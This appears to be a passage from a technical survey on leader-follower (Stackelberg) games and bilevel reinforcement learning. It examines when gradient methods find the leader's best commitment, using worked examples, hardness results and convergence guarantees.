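In a robust Markov decision process, an agent doesn't know the transition rule exactly and wants the best value under the worst rule in a given set, called the ambiguity set. One can treat nature as a follower that picks this worst rule after seeing the agent's policy. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, prove that

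max Φ − Φ(π) ≤ (D√(|S||A|)/(1−γ) + L/(2ℓ)) · ‖∇Φ̃(π)‖,

where Φ̃ is again the Moreau envelope and L bounds the size of the gradient of the agent's value. The second constant is negligible. With γ = 0.9 and four actions it is 0.014, while the first is at least 20.

The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop finds a transition rule within a tolerance of the worst one, and the outer loop takes an ordinary policy gradient step against that rule. The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each outer step, so the inner loop can be less accurate early on. With γ = 0.9, the tolerance falls at least a hundredfold in 44 steps.

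The inner problem is tractable if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the transitions in each state separately. Nature then resembles an ordinary follower, and the earlier treatment of ties still applies. For general ambiguity sets, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues nevertheless state that their method converges to the optimum for any compact ambiguity set if the inner loop is accurate enough.

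A small example contradicts this. An agent chooses Left or Right in each of two states and is equally likely to start in either. Under one rule, Right gives a reward of 1 in both states. Left moves the agent from the first state to the second, and in the second state Left ends the game with no reward. The other rule swaps Left and Right. Nature must apply the same rule in both states. Under either rule, playing Right in the first state reduces the reward by 0.2. There is no discounting.

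Suppose the agent plays Right in the first state and plays Left two thirds of the time in the second. It gets 0.57 under either rule. If it raises its probability of Left in the first state by a small δ, it loses 0.23δ under one rule and gains 0.27δ under the other. To make up the loss, it would have to play Left less often in the second state by at least 0.47δ. It would then lose at least 0.47δ under the other rule, which is more than the 0.27δ it gained. So no small change raises the worse of the two values, and the agent is at a local maximum. Yet it could guarantee 0.67 by playing Left in the first state and Left a third of the time in the second.

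Nature only has to compare two rules here, so the inner loop is trivial. The guarantee fails where the two rules give the leader the same return, because the average of their gradients is not the gradient under either rule. A small amount of discounting shifts the local maximum but doesn't remove it. With a rectangular set, nature could choose a rule for each state, and the problem would not arise.

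Later papers add methods for tractable robust problems. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the global guarantee to softmax policies. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) replaces the nested loops with a single loop and proves that it converges to the optimal policy with complexity of order 1/ε⁴. In its experiments, the single loop converged faster and more steadily than the nested version.

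### Leaders that restrict the follower

The inequality Φ(x′) ≤ V(x′, y) also assumes that the follower can still play y after the leader switches to x′. This can fail when the leader's choice limits what the follower may do. Suppose that a leader spends x² on a lock, with x between 0 and 1, and a thief can then steal any amount y up to 1 − x. The leader's payoff is −x² − y and the thief's is the exact opposite, so the game is zero-sum. The thief takes everything it can, which gives

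Φ(x) = −x² − (1 − x).

The leader's best choice is x = ½, where it loses 0.75. Its partial gradient, which holds the thief's haul fixed, is −2x, so a leader that follows it buys no lock and loses 1. The partial and total gradients differ even though the game is zero-sum, because the limit on y depends on x.

*Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) studies Markov games with limits of this kind, where states and actions are continuous. It corrects the gradient with a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the follower would gain from a slightly looser limit. The thief's multiplier is 1, and adding it to the leader's slope gives 1 − 2x, the true slope of Φ.

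Their guarantee relies on concavity rather than gradient domination. For a maximising leader, their definition of a convex-concave game assumes that Φ itself is concave, so any stationary point is globally optimal. They give conditions on the rewards, transitions and constraints that are sufficient for Φ to be concave. The assumption excludes hard cases, since the problem is NP-hard in general even if the payoff is convex-concave and the constraints are linear.

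In each round, the algorithm by Goktas and colleagues first approximates the follower's reply and its multiplier, then updates the leader. After roughly 1/(ε²δ²) gradient evaluations, it comes within ε + δ of the leader's best value and violates the constraints by at most δ. They tested it on problems in which an agent must reach a target while avoiding obstacles that move deliberately. The Stackelberg policies were safer and reached their targets more reliably than Nash policies.

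### Security games

Stackelberg security games, a well-studied class of general-sum games, also have no bad local equilibria. In these games, a leader divides protection among several targets, and an attacker then picks one to attack. More protection on the attacked target is better for the leader and worse for the attacker, but the two may value the targets differently.

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, prove that every local Stackelberg equilibrium of such a game gives the leader the same payoff as the global one. A commitment is a local equilibrium if no small change to it helps the leader, with ties broken in the leader's favour. The proof requires that payoffs change steadily with protection and that the leader can use less protection than it has.

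Suppose a local equilibrium gave the leader less than the global one. The leader can remove protection from targets the attacker doesn't want without changing its own payoff, so assume it has done so in both equilibria. Earlier work on security games shows that the attacker then does better at the local equilibrium than at the global one. Every target the attacker is willing to attack at the local equilibrium must therefore have less protection than at the global one. The leader can add a little protection to all of these targets without exceeding what the global equilibrium uses. If it balances the additions so that the attacker remains indifferent among the targets, its own payoff rises, so the original commitment was not a local equilibrium.

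For example, take two targets and one unit of protection. The first target is worth 4 to the attacker and 1 to the leader, and the second is worth 2 and 3. If a share x protects the first target and the rest protects the second, the attacker expects 4(1 − x) from the first and 2x from the second. It attacks the first when x is below ⅔ and the second when x is above. The leader's reduced objective is

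Φ(x) = x − 1 for x < ⅔, and Φ(x) = −3x for x > ⅔.

Φ jumps from −⅓ to −2 at x = ⅔, but it slopes up towards that point from both sides, whereas in the commitment game it sloped up away from the jump on one side. The security result still doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent converges. A leader whose steps carry it slightly past ⅔ loses 2 until it steps back.

The result concerns one-shot games, and even finding a local equilibrium can be slow when the follower is learning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs and faces a follower that replies to the average of all the leader's past play. After t rounds, one more round can move that average by only about 1/t, so trying commitments far from it takes a very long time. Earlier researchers had shown that approximating the global equilibrium against such a follower can take a number of rounds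 exponential in the number of follower actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a local equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence in general games.

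## Why does the guarantee fail in general-sum games?

Security games have a structure that most general-sum games lack. To see what goes wrong without it, let y be the followers' reply to the leader policy x, and let y′ be their reply to another policy x′. With V as the leader's value, its gain from switching to x′ splits into two parts:

Φ(x′) − Φ(x) = [V(x′, y) − V(x, y)] + [V(x′, y′) − V(x′, y)].

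The first bracket is the direct gain, which the leader would make if the followers kept playing y. The second is the reply gain, which the leader makes because the followers switch to y′. In a zero-sum game the reply gain is never positive, and the earlier proof relied on this. In a general-sum game it can be positive or negative. When the leader in the commitment game moves from always playing Up to mixing evenly, its direct gain is −0.5 and its reply gain is 2.

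Gradient domination bounds only the direct gain, and the bound depends on the partial gradient. The partial gradient may not be zero at a stationary point of Φ, so even the direct gain can be positive there.

This problem also arises in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025), where a leader faces an infinitely large population of identical followers. The mean field is the distribution of these followers over states. If it were fixed, every stationary point of the leader's value would be globally optimal. But the mean field depends on the leader's policy, so the policy affects Φ both directly and through the mean field. Zeng and colleagues remark that Φ therefore loses gradient domination, and they prove convergence only to a stationary point.

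The failure depends on how the replies affect the leader. Composition alone doesn't explain it, because Φ is also a composite function in zero-sum games.

### Identical interests

The guarantee can fail even when the leader and follower want exactly the same thing. Take the earlier coordination game, where both players earn 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B and 0 otherwise, and let one of them lead. If the leader commits to A with probability p, the follower expects 2p from A and 1 − p from B. It picks the larger, and the leader earns the same amount:

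Φ(p) = max(2p, 1 − p).

This function falls from 1 at p = 0 to ⅔ at p = ⅓, then rises to 2 at p = 1. At p = 0 the leader can only raise p, and the slope in that direction is −1. So p = 0 is a stationary point, and in fact a strict local maximum, although the leader could earn 2. Gradient domination would require a constant C with

2 − 1 ≤ C · 0,

and no such constant exists.

For each fixed reply, the leader's payoff is linear in p and satisfies gradient domination with a constant of 1. The game has only one state, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is also 1, and changing the starting distribution can't help. The guarantee fails because of how the follower chooses among these linear payoffs. An opponent picks the reply that minimizes the leader's payoff, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. But a follower that shares the leader's interests picks the maximum, which is convex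 and can therefore have a local maximum at every corner. If there are n actions and matching on action i pays vᵢ > 0, then Φ(p) = maxᵢ vᵢpᵢ, and all n pure commitments are strict local maxima.

A perfect follower can make the bad outcome more likely. With a perfect follower, a leader that starts uniformly at random ends at B one third of the time. When both players climb their gradients simultaneously, they end at B from two ninths of starting points. The difference arises because a perfect follower switches to B as soon as p is below ⅓, whereas a follower that is still learning may start with a high probability of playing A, which moves the leader towards A.

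In this game, the more the leader loses by getting stuck at B, the fewer starting points lead there. If matching on A gave the leader M instead of 2, a leader stuck at B would lose M − 1, but only starting points below 1/(M + 1) would lead there. The average loss from a random start would be (M − 1)/(M + 1), which is always less than 1.

### A jump at the optimum

The commitment game is less forgiving, because its reduced objective drops by 2 just past the maximum.

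| p | Reply | Φ(p) | Slope | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | Right | 3.499 | 1 | almost optimal |
| 0.5 | Right, by a favourable tie | 3.5 | none | the global maximum |
| 0.501 | Left | 1.501 | 1 | just past the jump |
| 1 | Left | 2 | 1 | a local maximum and the simultaneous equilibrium |

The slope doesn't account for the jump. At p = 0.499, the first-order test predicts a gain of 0.501 from moving to p = 1, but the move actually loses 1.499. At p = 1 the slope is still 1, but increasing p further would leave the feasible set, so the point counts as stationary. Small steps lead there from every starting point. The size of the first-order gain therefore doesn't show whether a commitment is good or bad.

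Φ can jump in this way in any finite one-shot game with one follower. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore consider gradient-based tests inappropriate for such games and compare payoffs directly. Their test accepts a commitment if no other commitment within distance δ improves the leader's payoff by more than εδ, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

This test handles the jump correctly but is still local. In the commitment game, p = 1 and p = ½ are a distance of 1 apart, so p = 1 passes for every δ below 1, even with ε = 0.

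### Smooth games with bad stationary points

Φ has a kink in the coordination game and a jump in the commitment game, but it can have bad local maxima without either. Suppose that the leader chooses a number u, the follower chooses a number v, and their payoffs are

−½(u − 2 sin v)² for the leader and −½(v − u)² for the follower.

With the other player's choice fixed, each payoff is a downward parabola in the player's own choice and satisfies the PL condition. The follower's best reply is unique and simply copies the leader, v = u. Substituting it gives

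Φ(u) = −½(u − 2 sin u)².

*Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization* (2024) uses this function, with the sign reversed for a minimising leader, to show that the reduced objective can violate the PL condition even when both original objectives satisfy it. According to the paper, convexity can be lost in the same way.

The leader's best value is 0, which it gets at u = 0, for example. But Φ also has a local maximum at u = 7π/3 (about 7.33), where the leader's value is −15.7. A leader that starts anywhere between 5.24 and 11.52 climbs to it. The partial gradient there is −5.6, so the leader would gain by lowering u if v stayed fixed. But the follower copies the change, so 2 sin v falls by the same amount as u to first order, which leaves u − 2 sin v unchanged and the leader no better off.

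Zeng and colleagues rule out such cancellations with an assumption they call gradient alignment. It requires the partial and total gradients to form an acute angle and limits how much longer either can be than the other, so if one is zero, the other must be too.

This assumption is weaker than those in earlier work, which assumed that the leader's reward does not depend on the mean field and that the followers' problem does not depend on the leader's actions. But it still excludes many games in which commitment is valuable. At a stationary point of Φ, alignment makes the partial gradient zero, and single-agent gradient domination then makes the leader's policy a best reply to the followers' current behaviour. The leader has therefore reached an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. The three-firm market violates the assumption because, at its simultaneous equilibrium, the partial gradient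 is 0 but the total gradient is 1/6.

Alignment doesn't limit the reply gain either. In the coordination game, the partial and total gradients are equal wherever Φ has a gradient, yet the leader can still get stuck at B.

### A trap that coverage doesn't remove

For a single learner, a starting distribution that covers every state removes all bad stationary points. The same remedy can fail for a leader, as in the centipede game that Dibangoye and colleagues study. The leader and follower alternate turns, with two each, and either can end the game by taking the larger share of the pot.

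| Who takes | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, first turn | 0 | 2 |
| Leader, second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Follower, second turn | 2 | 4 |

If play reaches the follower's second turn, the follower always takes. Dibangoye and colleagues consider a rule that improves the leader's choice in one state at a time while keeping the follower's value in that state unchanged. A leader that takes at both turns earns 1, and the rule cannot improve its choices, although always continuing would earn it 2.

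Gradient ascent runs into the same problem. Let a and b be the probabilities that the leader continues at its first and second turns. At its first turn, the follower gets 2 from taking and expects 1 + 3b from continuing, so it continues only if b is at least ⅓. The reduced objective is therefore

Φ(a, b) = 1 − a for b < ⅓, and Φ(a, b) = 1 + a(2 − b) for b ≥ ⅓.

The best commitment is a = 1 and b = ⅓, which earns the leader 8/3. If b starts below ⅓, the leader lowers a to 0, never changes b and ends with a payoff of 1. If b starts above ⅓, the leader raises a but also lowers b, because taking at its second turn earns more. Once b drops below ⅓, the follower takes at its first turn, so the leader lowers a to 0. With small steps, the leader ends with 1 from every starting point.

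If play instead starts at each of the four turns with equal probability, a leader that takes at both its turns earns 1.5 on average, while the best commitment earns 2.5. Raising either probability from a = b = 0 lowers the leader's value at a rate of ¼, so this policy is a strict local maximum. With the wider starting distribution, the leader has more reason to take at its second turn, and taking there discourages the follower from continuing.

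### How hard is it to find the best commitment?

A game can be easy to solve even when gradient ascent fails on it. For one-shot games with one follower, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a simple method in 2006. For each follower action, the method solves a linear program to find the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best reply. It then picks the mixture with the highest payoff. In the commitment game, the program for Left finds p = 1, worth 2, and the program for Right finds p = ½, worth 3.5. Gradient ascent fails because it uses only the slope for the current reply and doesn't compare these two solutions.

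The method solves one linear program per follower action, so it runs in polynomial time. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) notes that efficient methods exist whether the follower breaks ties for or against the leader. Adding a second follower or several states usually makes the problem much harder.

| Game | Finding the leader's best commitment |
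|---|---|
| One-shot, one follower | polynomial time |
| One-shot, one follower whose payoffs the leader is unsure of | NP-hard |
| One-shot, two followers at a Nash equilibrium | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| One-shot, followers coordinated by shared random signals | polynomial time |
| Markov game, one follower, stationary commitment | NP-hard |
| Markov game, one follower, unlimited memory, no signals | NP-hard |
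| Markov game, one follower, unlimited memory and signals | polynomial time to approximate |

With two followers, the difficulty can lie entirely in the game between them. In *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017) use a known method to turn a logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose their last action, and it has other equilibria only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The leader can either end play, which gives everyone ¼, or let the two followers play this game, in which case the leader earns 0 if both choose their last action and 1 otherwise.

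Let q be the probability that the leader lets them play. If the followers choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader, then

Φ(q) = ¼ + ¾q if the formula can be satisfied, and Φ(q) = ¼ − ¼q if it cannot.

Φ is a straight line in both cases, so it has no bad stationary points, but deciding whether it slopes up or down is NP-hard. The difficulty lies in finding the right equilibrium. Given that equilibrium, a gradient method could easily increase Φ.

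Basilico and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader even 1/p(n) of the optimal payoff, where n is the size of the game and p is any polynomial. This holds even in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

In a Markov game with one follower, computing the reply to a fixed stationary policy is easy, so the difficulty must lie in Φ itself. Letchford and colleagues' proof for stationary commitments, described earlier, builds a game from a logical formula with M clauses. The leader earns 1 if an assignment satisfies every clause and at most 1 − 1/M otherwise, so getting within less than 1/M of the optimum is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, Φ cannot be smooth and satisfy gradient domination with polynomially bounded constants in all such games, because gradient ascent would then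 get that close in polynomial time.

Their proof for leaders with unlimited memory uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most W. The follower can leave at a cost of W or enter. If it enters, chance picks an item i, and the follower accepts or refuses it. Accepting gives the leader the item's value and costs the follower its weight. If the follower refuses, the leader imposes the same cost with probability xᵢ and gets nothing. (Apart from the cost of leaving, the payoffs are scaled up by the number of items to offset the random draw.)

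The follower accepts an item only if xᵢ = 1, since refusing has a lower cost at any lower probability. It enters only if its expected total cost is at most W. The leader's best commitment therefore sets xᵢ = 1 for the items in the best knapsack and 0 for the rest.

In this game, the follower refuses every item and the leader earns 0 whenever every xᵢ is below 1. Φ is therefore constant over the interior of the policy set. Its gradient there is zero, so every policy in the interior is a stationary point, and each has the worst possible value.

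Some hardness results depend on restrictions that gradient methods don't share. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic memoryless commitment is NP-hard. In their construction, the follower accepts or refuses an offer. If it accepts, the leader acts alone in a Markov decision process and must keep the follower's expected cost below a limit. A leader that can randomise can solve this particular problem with a linear program.

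### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These hardness proofs concern the hardest games in a class. They don't show that hard games are common, that exact methods need exponential time, or that gradient ascent will fail in a particular game.

Restricting the class of games can make the problem easy again. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2018) identifies two kinds of polymatrix game in which the best commitment can be found in polynomial time when the number of followers is fixed. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for Markov games in which players take turns and can coordinate their actions through signals.

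Basilico and colleagues tested several methods on games with a leader, two followers and random payoffs. Global solvers found the exact optimum in games with up to nine actions per player, and solutions provably at least 65% as good as the optimum in games with up to 40. A local solver, even with 30 random starts, achieved a median of only 10% to 20% of the optimum in games with up to seven actions.

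That comparison is weaker evidence about Φ than it first appears, because the local solver adjusted all three players' strategies together, under constraints that forced the followers into equilibrium, and those constraints may have caused many of its failures. Another method varied only the leader's strategy and solved the followers' game exactly at each trial. It reached about 90% of the optimum on average in games with up to ten actions, but became impractical at 20 because each solution took too long. For random games of this kind, searching Φ may therefore be easier than solving the followers' game. However, this method fits a model of Φ over the whole strategy space, so its success doesn't show that gradient ascent would do as well.

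In Dibangoye and colleagues' benchmarks, the planning method mattered most when the players' interests partly conflicted. In a six-step centipede game, their full planner earned the leader 4.67, while backward induction and a planner that assumed a myopic follower each earned 1. In the fully cooperative and fully adversarial games, all three methods earned the same. Planning is easy when interests are identical because the planner can choose both players' actions together. A leader that adjusts only its own policy by gradient steps can't do this, so it can get stuck at B.

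## What do smoother follower replies restore?

In several of the failures so far, the follower's best reply stays the same as the leader's policy changes, then jumps. A follower that also earns a bonus for acting randomly shifts its reply gradually. The leader's reduced objective Φ then has a gradient everywhere, which is why most theorems in bilevel reinforcement learning assume a follower of this kind. Following the gradient leads to a stationary point of the smoothed game, which may still be a poor commitment in either that game or the original.

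### A unique reply

Suppose the follower's actions in some state have values Q(b), and it chooses probabilities ν(b) to maximise

Σ_b ν(b) Q(b) − τ Σ_b ν(b) log ν(b).

The second term is τ times the entropy of the follower's choice, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The objective is strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximiser,

ν(b) = exp(Q(b)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b′)/τ).

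Actions of equal value get equal probabilities, so there is no need for a tie-breaking convention.

In a Markov decision process, the values depend on the follower's later behaviour, including its later bonuses. Let x be the leader's choice and r_x the follower's reward. The optimal values satisfy

Q*(s,b) = r_x(s,b) + γ E[V*(s′)] and V*(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q*(s,b)/τ).

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use the fact that substituting the first equation into the second gives a contraction. Applying it to two candidate value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least γ. It therefore has a single fixed point V*, which determines a single reply,

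ν*(b|s) = exp((Q*(s,b) − V*(s))/τ).

### A hypergradient without second derivatives

The general formula for the total gradient, also called the hypergradient, inverts a matrix of second derivatives, because it defines the reply only as a point where the follower's gradient is zero. The softmax form gives the reply explicitly, so one can differentiate it directly. Suppose for now that the leader controls only the follower's rewards. Then

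∇ log ν*(b|s) = (∇Q*(s,b) − ∇V*(s)) / τ,

∇Q*(s,b) = ∇r_x(s,b) + γ E[∇V*(s′)],

∇V*(s) = Σ_b ν*(b|s) ∇Q*(s,b),

where every gradient is with respect to x. The last two lines are the usual equations for value functions, with ∇r_x in place of the reward. So ∇Q*(s,b) is the discounted sum of reward gradients that the follower can expect to collect after taking action b in state s. One can estimate it from play, or compute it exactly by solving a linear system with the matrix I − γP, where P holds the follower's transition probabilities. This matrix is always invertible.

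If the leader earns ℓ on a path of states and follower actions, the policy gradient identity gives

∇Φ = E[∇ℓ] + (1/τ) · E[ℓ · Σ_h (∇Q*(s_h,b_h) − ∇V*(s_h))],

where h runs over the steps of the path. The first term is the partial gradient and the second is the effect of the follower's changing reply. Yang and colleagues derive this formula for a leader that minimises a loss. The factor 1/τ makes the second term harder to estimate as the temperature falls, since it multiplies any sampling noise as well.

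In the commitment game, where the leader plays Up with probability p, let s be the probability that the smoothed follower plays Right. Left is worth p to the follower and Right is worth 1 − p, so

s = σ((1 − 2p)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

The partial gradient is 1 and the reply term is −4s(1 − s)/τ. At p = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, they add up to −3.2. With the exact follower, the slope at this point was 1, which led the leader to raise p past ½, where the follower switches to Left. The smoothed follower already plays Left 12% of the time at p = 0.4, and that share grows so fast with p that the leader gains by lowering p.

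The formula is awkward to use in large problems, because estimating ∇Q* − ∇V* takes several paths that start in the same state with different follower actions. Thoma, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a short piece of algebra. In a given state, the reply term is proportional to the covariance, over the follower's actions, between the leader's value Q_L(s,b) and ∇Q*(s,b). One can compute a covariance by subtracting the mean from either factor, so they subtract it from the leader's value:

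E[Q_L · (∇Q* − E∇Q*)] = E[(Q_L − E Q_L) · ∇Q*].

The Benefit, Q_L − E Q_L, measures how much better an action is for the leader than the follower's average action. Ordinary play now provides usable estimates, even if no state recurs.

Kudo and colleagues also let the leader influence transitions, which adds terms for the changed transition probabilities. This matters in Markov games, where the leader's actions usually affect the next state. They extend the formula to two-player Markov games in which the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own.

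### The commitment game at different temperatures

The leader earns 1 + p when the follower plays Left and 2 more when it plays Right, so the reduced objective at temperature τ is

Φ_τ(p) = 1 + p + 2σ((1 − 2p)/τ).

Its slope is zero where s(1 − s) = τ/4. At τ = 0.1, this gives a local maximum at p = 0.318, with value 3.27, and a minimum at p = 0.682, with value 1.73. The slope is positive beyond the minimum, so p = 1 is also a local maximum, with value 2.00. A leader reaches p = 0.318 if it starts below 0.682 and p = 1 if it starts above. With an exact follower, small steps led to p = 1 from every starting point, so the smoothing helps considerably.

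| τ | Good local maximum | Value with the smoothed follower | Value with an exact follower | Starts that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.470 | 3.47 | 3.47 | below 0.530 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 3.27 | 3.32 | below 0.682 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 2.77 | 3.06 | below 0.941 |
| above 1 | none | – | – | none |

At τ = 1, the slope of Φ_τ is zero at p = ½ and positive on either side, so p = ½ is a stationary point but not a local maximum. At any higher temperature, p = 1 is the only stationary point and the global maximum of Φ_τ. With guaranteed global convergence in the smoothed game, the leader would therefore end up at p = 1. Against an exact follower, that commitment gives the leader a payoff of 2, while the best available is 3.5.

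Heavy smoothing has the opposite effect in the coordination game, where both players earn 2 if they match on A and 1 if they match on B. At τ = 3 the bad maximum at B is gone, and from any start the leader reaches A, which is also the best commitment against an exact follower. A high temperature makes the follower less responsive, which helps when its responsiveness would trap both players at B but hurts when the leader gains by influencing the follower.

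One might start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. In the commitment game this usually works from τ = 0.5, because the leader settles near p = 0.06 and then follows the good maximum up towards ½. If the temperature starts at τ = 2, the leader moves to p = 1 and stays there as the temperature falls, because the slope there is above 0.10 at every temperature. Low temperatures also require small steps, because the curvature of Φ_τ reaches 0.77/τ². Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore divides the safe step size by a hundred.

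Smoothing preserves the global guarantee in a zero-sum game, provided the leader's value counts the follower's bonus with the opposite sign, so that the smoothed game is still zero-sum. When the follower's policy is fixed, the bonus is a fixed penalty at each state, and the earlier proof applies. If the starting distribution covers every state, every stationary point is then a global maximum of Φ_τ. The discounted bonus is at most τ log|B|/(1−γ), where |B| is the number of follower actions, so the leader loses at most this much against an exact follower. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.07.

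The two objectives are not uniformly close in the commitment game. However low the temperature, for p just below ½ the leader gets almost 3.5 from an exact follower and about 2.5 from a smoothed one.

### Penalising a suboptimal reply

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid differentiating the reply at all. They optimise the leader's and follower's policies together and subtract a penalty when the follower's policy is not a best reply. With V_F for the follower's value, a maximising leader's version is

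F_λ(x, ν) = V_L(x, ν) − λ · [max over ν′ of V_F(x, ν′) − V_F(x, ν)].

The bracket is the follower's shortfall. If all the follower's best replies to x give the same gradient of V_F, as they do when the reply is unique, the derivative of the shortfall is

∇ₓV_F(x, ν*(x)) − ∇ₓV_F(x, ν).

This needs only first derivatives, plus a separate run of reinforcement learning to approximate ν*(x).

The penalty weight λ controls how close the follower comes to a best reply. Shen and colleagues show that if the leader's value never exceeds C/2 in absolute value and λ is at least C/δ, a maximiser of F_λ leaves the follower within δ of its best value. The maximiser also gives the leader the highest value among all policy pairs in which the follower's shortfall is no larger than at the maximiser, so the problem is optimistic, like the strong convention.

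They also use gradient domination for the follower to relate the local solutions of the two problems. The constant in that inequality should be 1−γ times the smallest starting probability. One lemma mistakenly uses the reciprocal, but a later one uses the correct constant. An alternative penalty measures what the follower loses by using ν for one step and playing optimally afterwards. With an entropy bonus, this penalty is strongly convex in ν, so λ needs to grow only as 1/√δ.

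In the commitment game, the outcome depends heavily on λ. Suppose the follower is exact and gradient steps now adjust both p and s, where s is again the probability of Right. With λ = 1, the slope in s is always at least 1, so s rises to 1. Once s = 1, the slope in p is 1 when p < ½ and −1 when p > ½, so the leader ends at p = ½ with a payoff of 3.5. Any λ between ½ and 2 gives this result from every starting point.

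If λ is above 2, the trap returns at p = 1 and s = 0. Raising s there would add 2 per unit to the leader's value but λ per unit to the penalty, so neither variable moves. The bound C/δ requires a much larger λ. Payoffs here go up to 4, so C is 8, and a tolerance of δ = 0.1 requires λ = 80. A large weight makes the follower's policy almost a best reply, but F_λ then closely approximates Φ, including its bad local maximum.

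### What the theorems guarantee

Convergence theorems usually bound the squared length of the leader's gradient. Here ε is the target for that quantity, and logarithmic factors are omitted. For a finite problem with a fixed temperature, Yang and colleagues assume only that rewards and leader objectives are bounded and smooth. With exact gradients, their method takes about 1/ε iterations. If the transition rule is known, it can start each reply from the previous one, so a constant number of inner steps is enough. With sampled gradients, it needs 1/ε^3.5 samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the method of Thoma and colleagues. Kudo and colleagues estimate the same gradient as Thoma and colleagues in a different way, and argue that Thoma and colleagues' guarantee therefore still applies.

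*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a penalty method, which also covers continuous states and actions, needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples. The penalty weight is 1/σ for a small σ, and the resulting gradient has a squared error of order σ². Dividing by σ also magnifies the sampling noise, which adds an error of order 1/(σ²n) with n samples. Bringing both errors below ε requires σ² of order ε and n of order 1/ε² at each of 1/ε leader steps.

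Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, return to the softmax formula, which has no σ. With it, about 1/ε samples per step are enough, for a total of 1/ε². If a neural network cannot represent the exact softmax reply, the gradient has an error that more data cannot remove.

All these results concern a follower with a given objective, usually with a fixed entropy bonus. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, lower the temperature τ during training to reach a stationary point for the follower without the bonus. They first show that the smoothed replies converge to the most random of the follower's optimal policies as τ goes to zero. In the commitment game at p = ½, this policy plays the follower's two actions with equal probability, which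 gives the leader 2.5, so the limit matches neither the strong nor the weak convention.

When the temperature shrinks toward zero, the bound on the squared gradient falls as k^(−1/10) after k steps, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε¹⁰ samples. (The paper's conclusion gives ε^(−1/10) by mistake.) With a fixed temperature, the same algorithm needs 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, reaching ε = 0.01 takes a million samples with a fixed temperature and 10²⁰ with a shrinking one. The shrinking temperature falls as k^(−1/20), so it only halves in the first million steps.

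The theorems also assume that the Hessian of the follower's objective in its softmax scores is invertible at every policy. No softmax follower satisfies this assumption, even under the earlier convention of fixing one score per state. With two actions, the follower's value peaks at some score and levels off on both sides, so its second derivative is negative at the peak, positive further out and zero at some point in between. For a fixed temperature, the softmax formula still gives the gradient, so the result may be repairable. The problem is more serious with a vanishing temperature because Φ can jump, as it does in the commitment game.

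Randomness in the follower's learning can have the same smoothing effect as an entropy bonus. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study followers with constraints such as a safety budget. The best replies of these followers may be neither unique nor continuous in the leader's choice. The paper defines the leader's objective as the leader's expected outcome under the policy that a given learning algorithm returns for the follower.

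To differentiate this objective, the method replaces each reward the follower trains on with a coin flip with the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The leader's choice then affects the follower's training only through the probabilities of the coin flips, which have simple derivatives. The method needs about 1/ε⁸ samples when the follower's accuracy is also ε.

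| Work | Assumptions about the follower | Cost | Guarantee: stationary point of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | near-exact best replies available | λ/ε iterations | the penalised objective F_λ |
| Thoma and colleagues | finite, fixed τ | 1/ε⁴ samples | Φ_τ |
| Kudo and colleagues | fixed τ | as for Thoma and colleagues | Φ_τ |
| Yang and colleagues | finite, fixed τ, leader sets only rewards | 1/ε^3.5 samples | Φ_τ |
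| Gaur and colleagues | PL condition on a mixed objective | 1/ε³ samples | Φ, up to approximation error |
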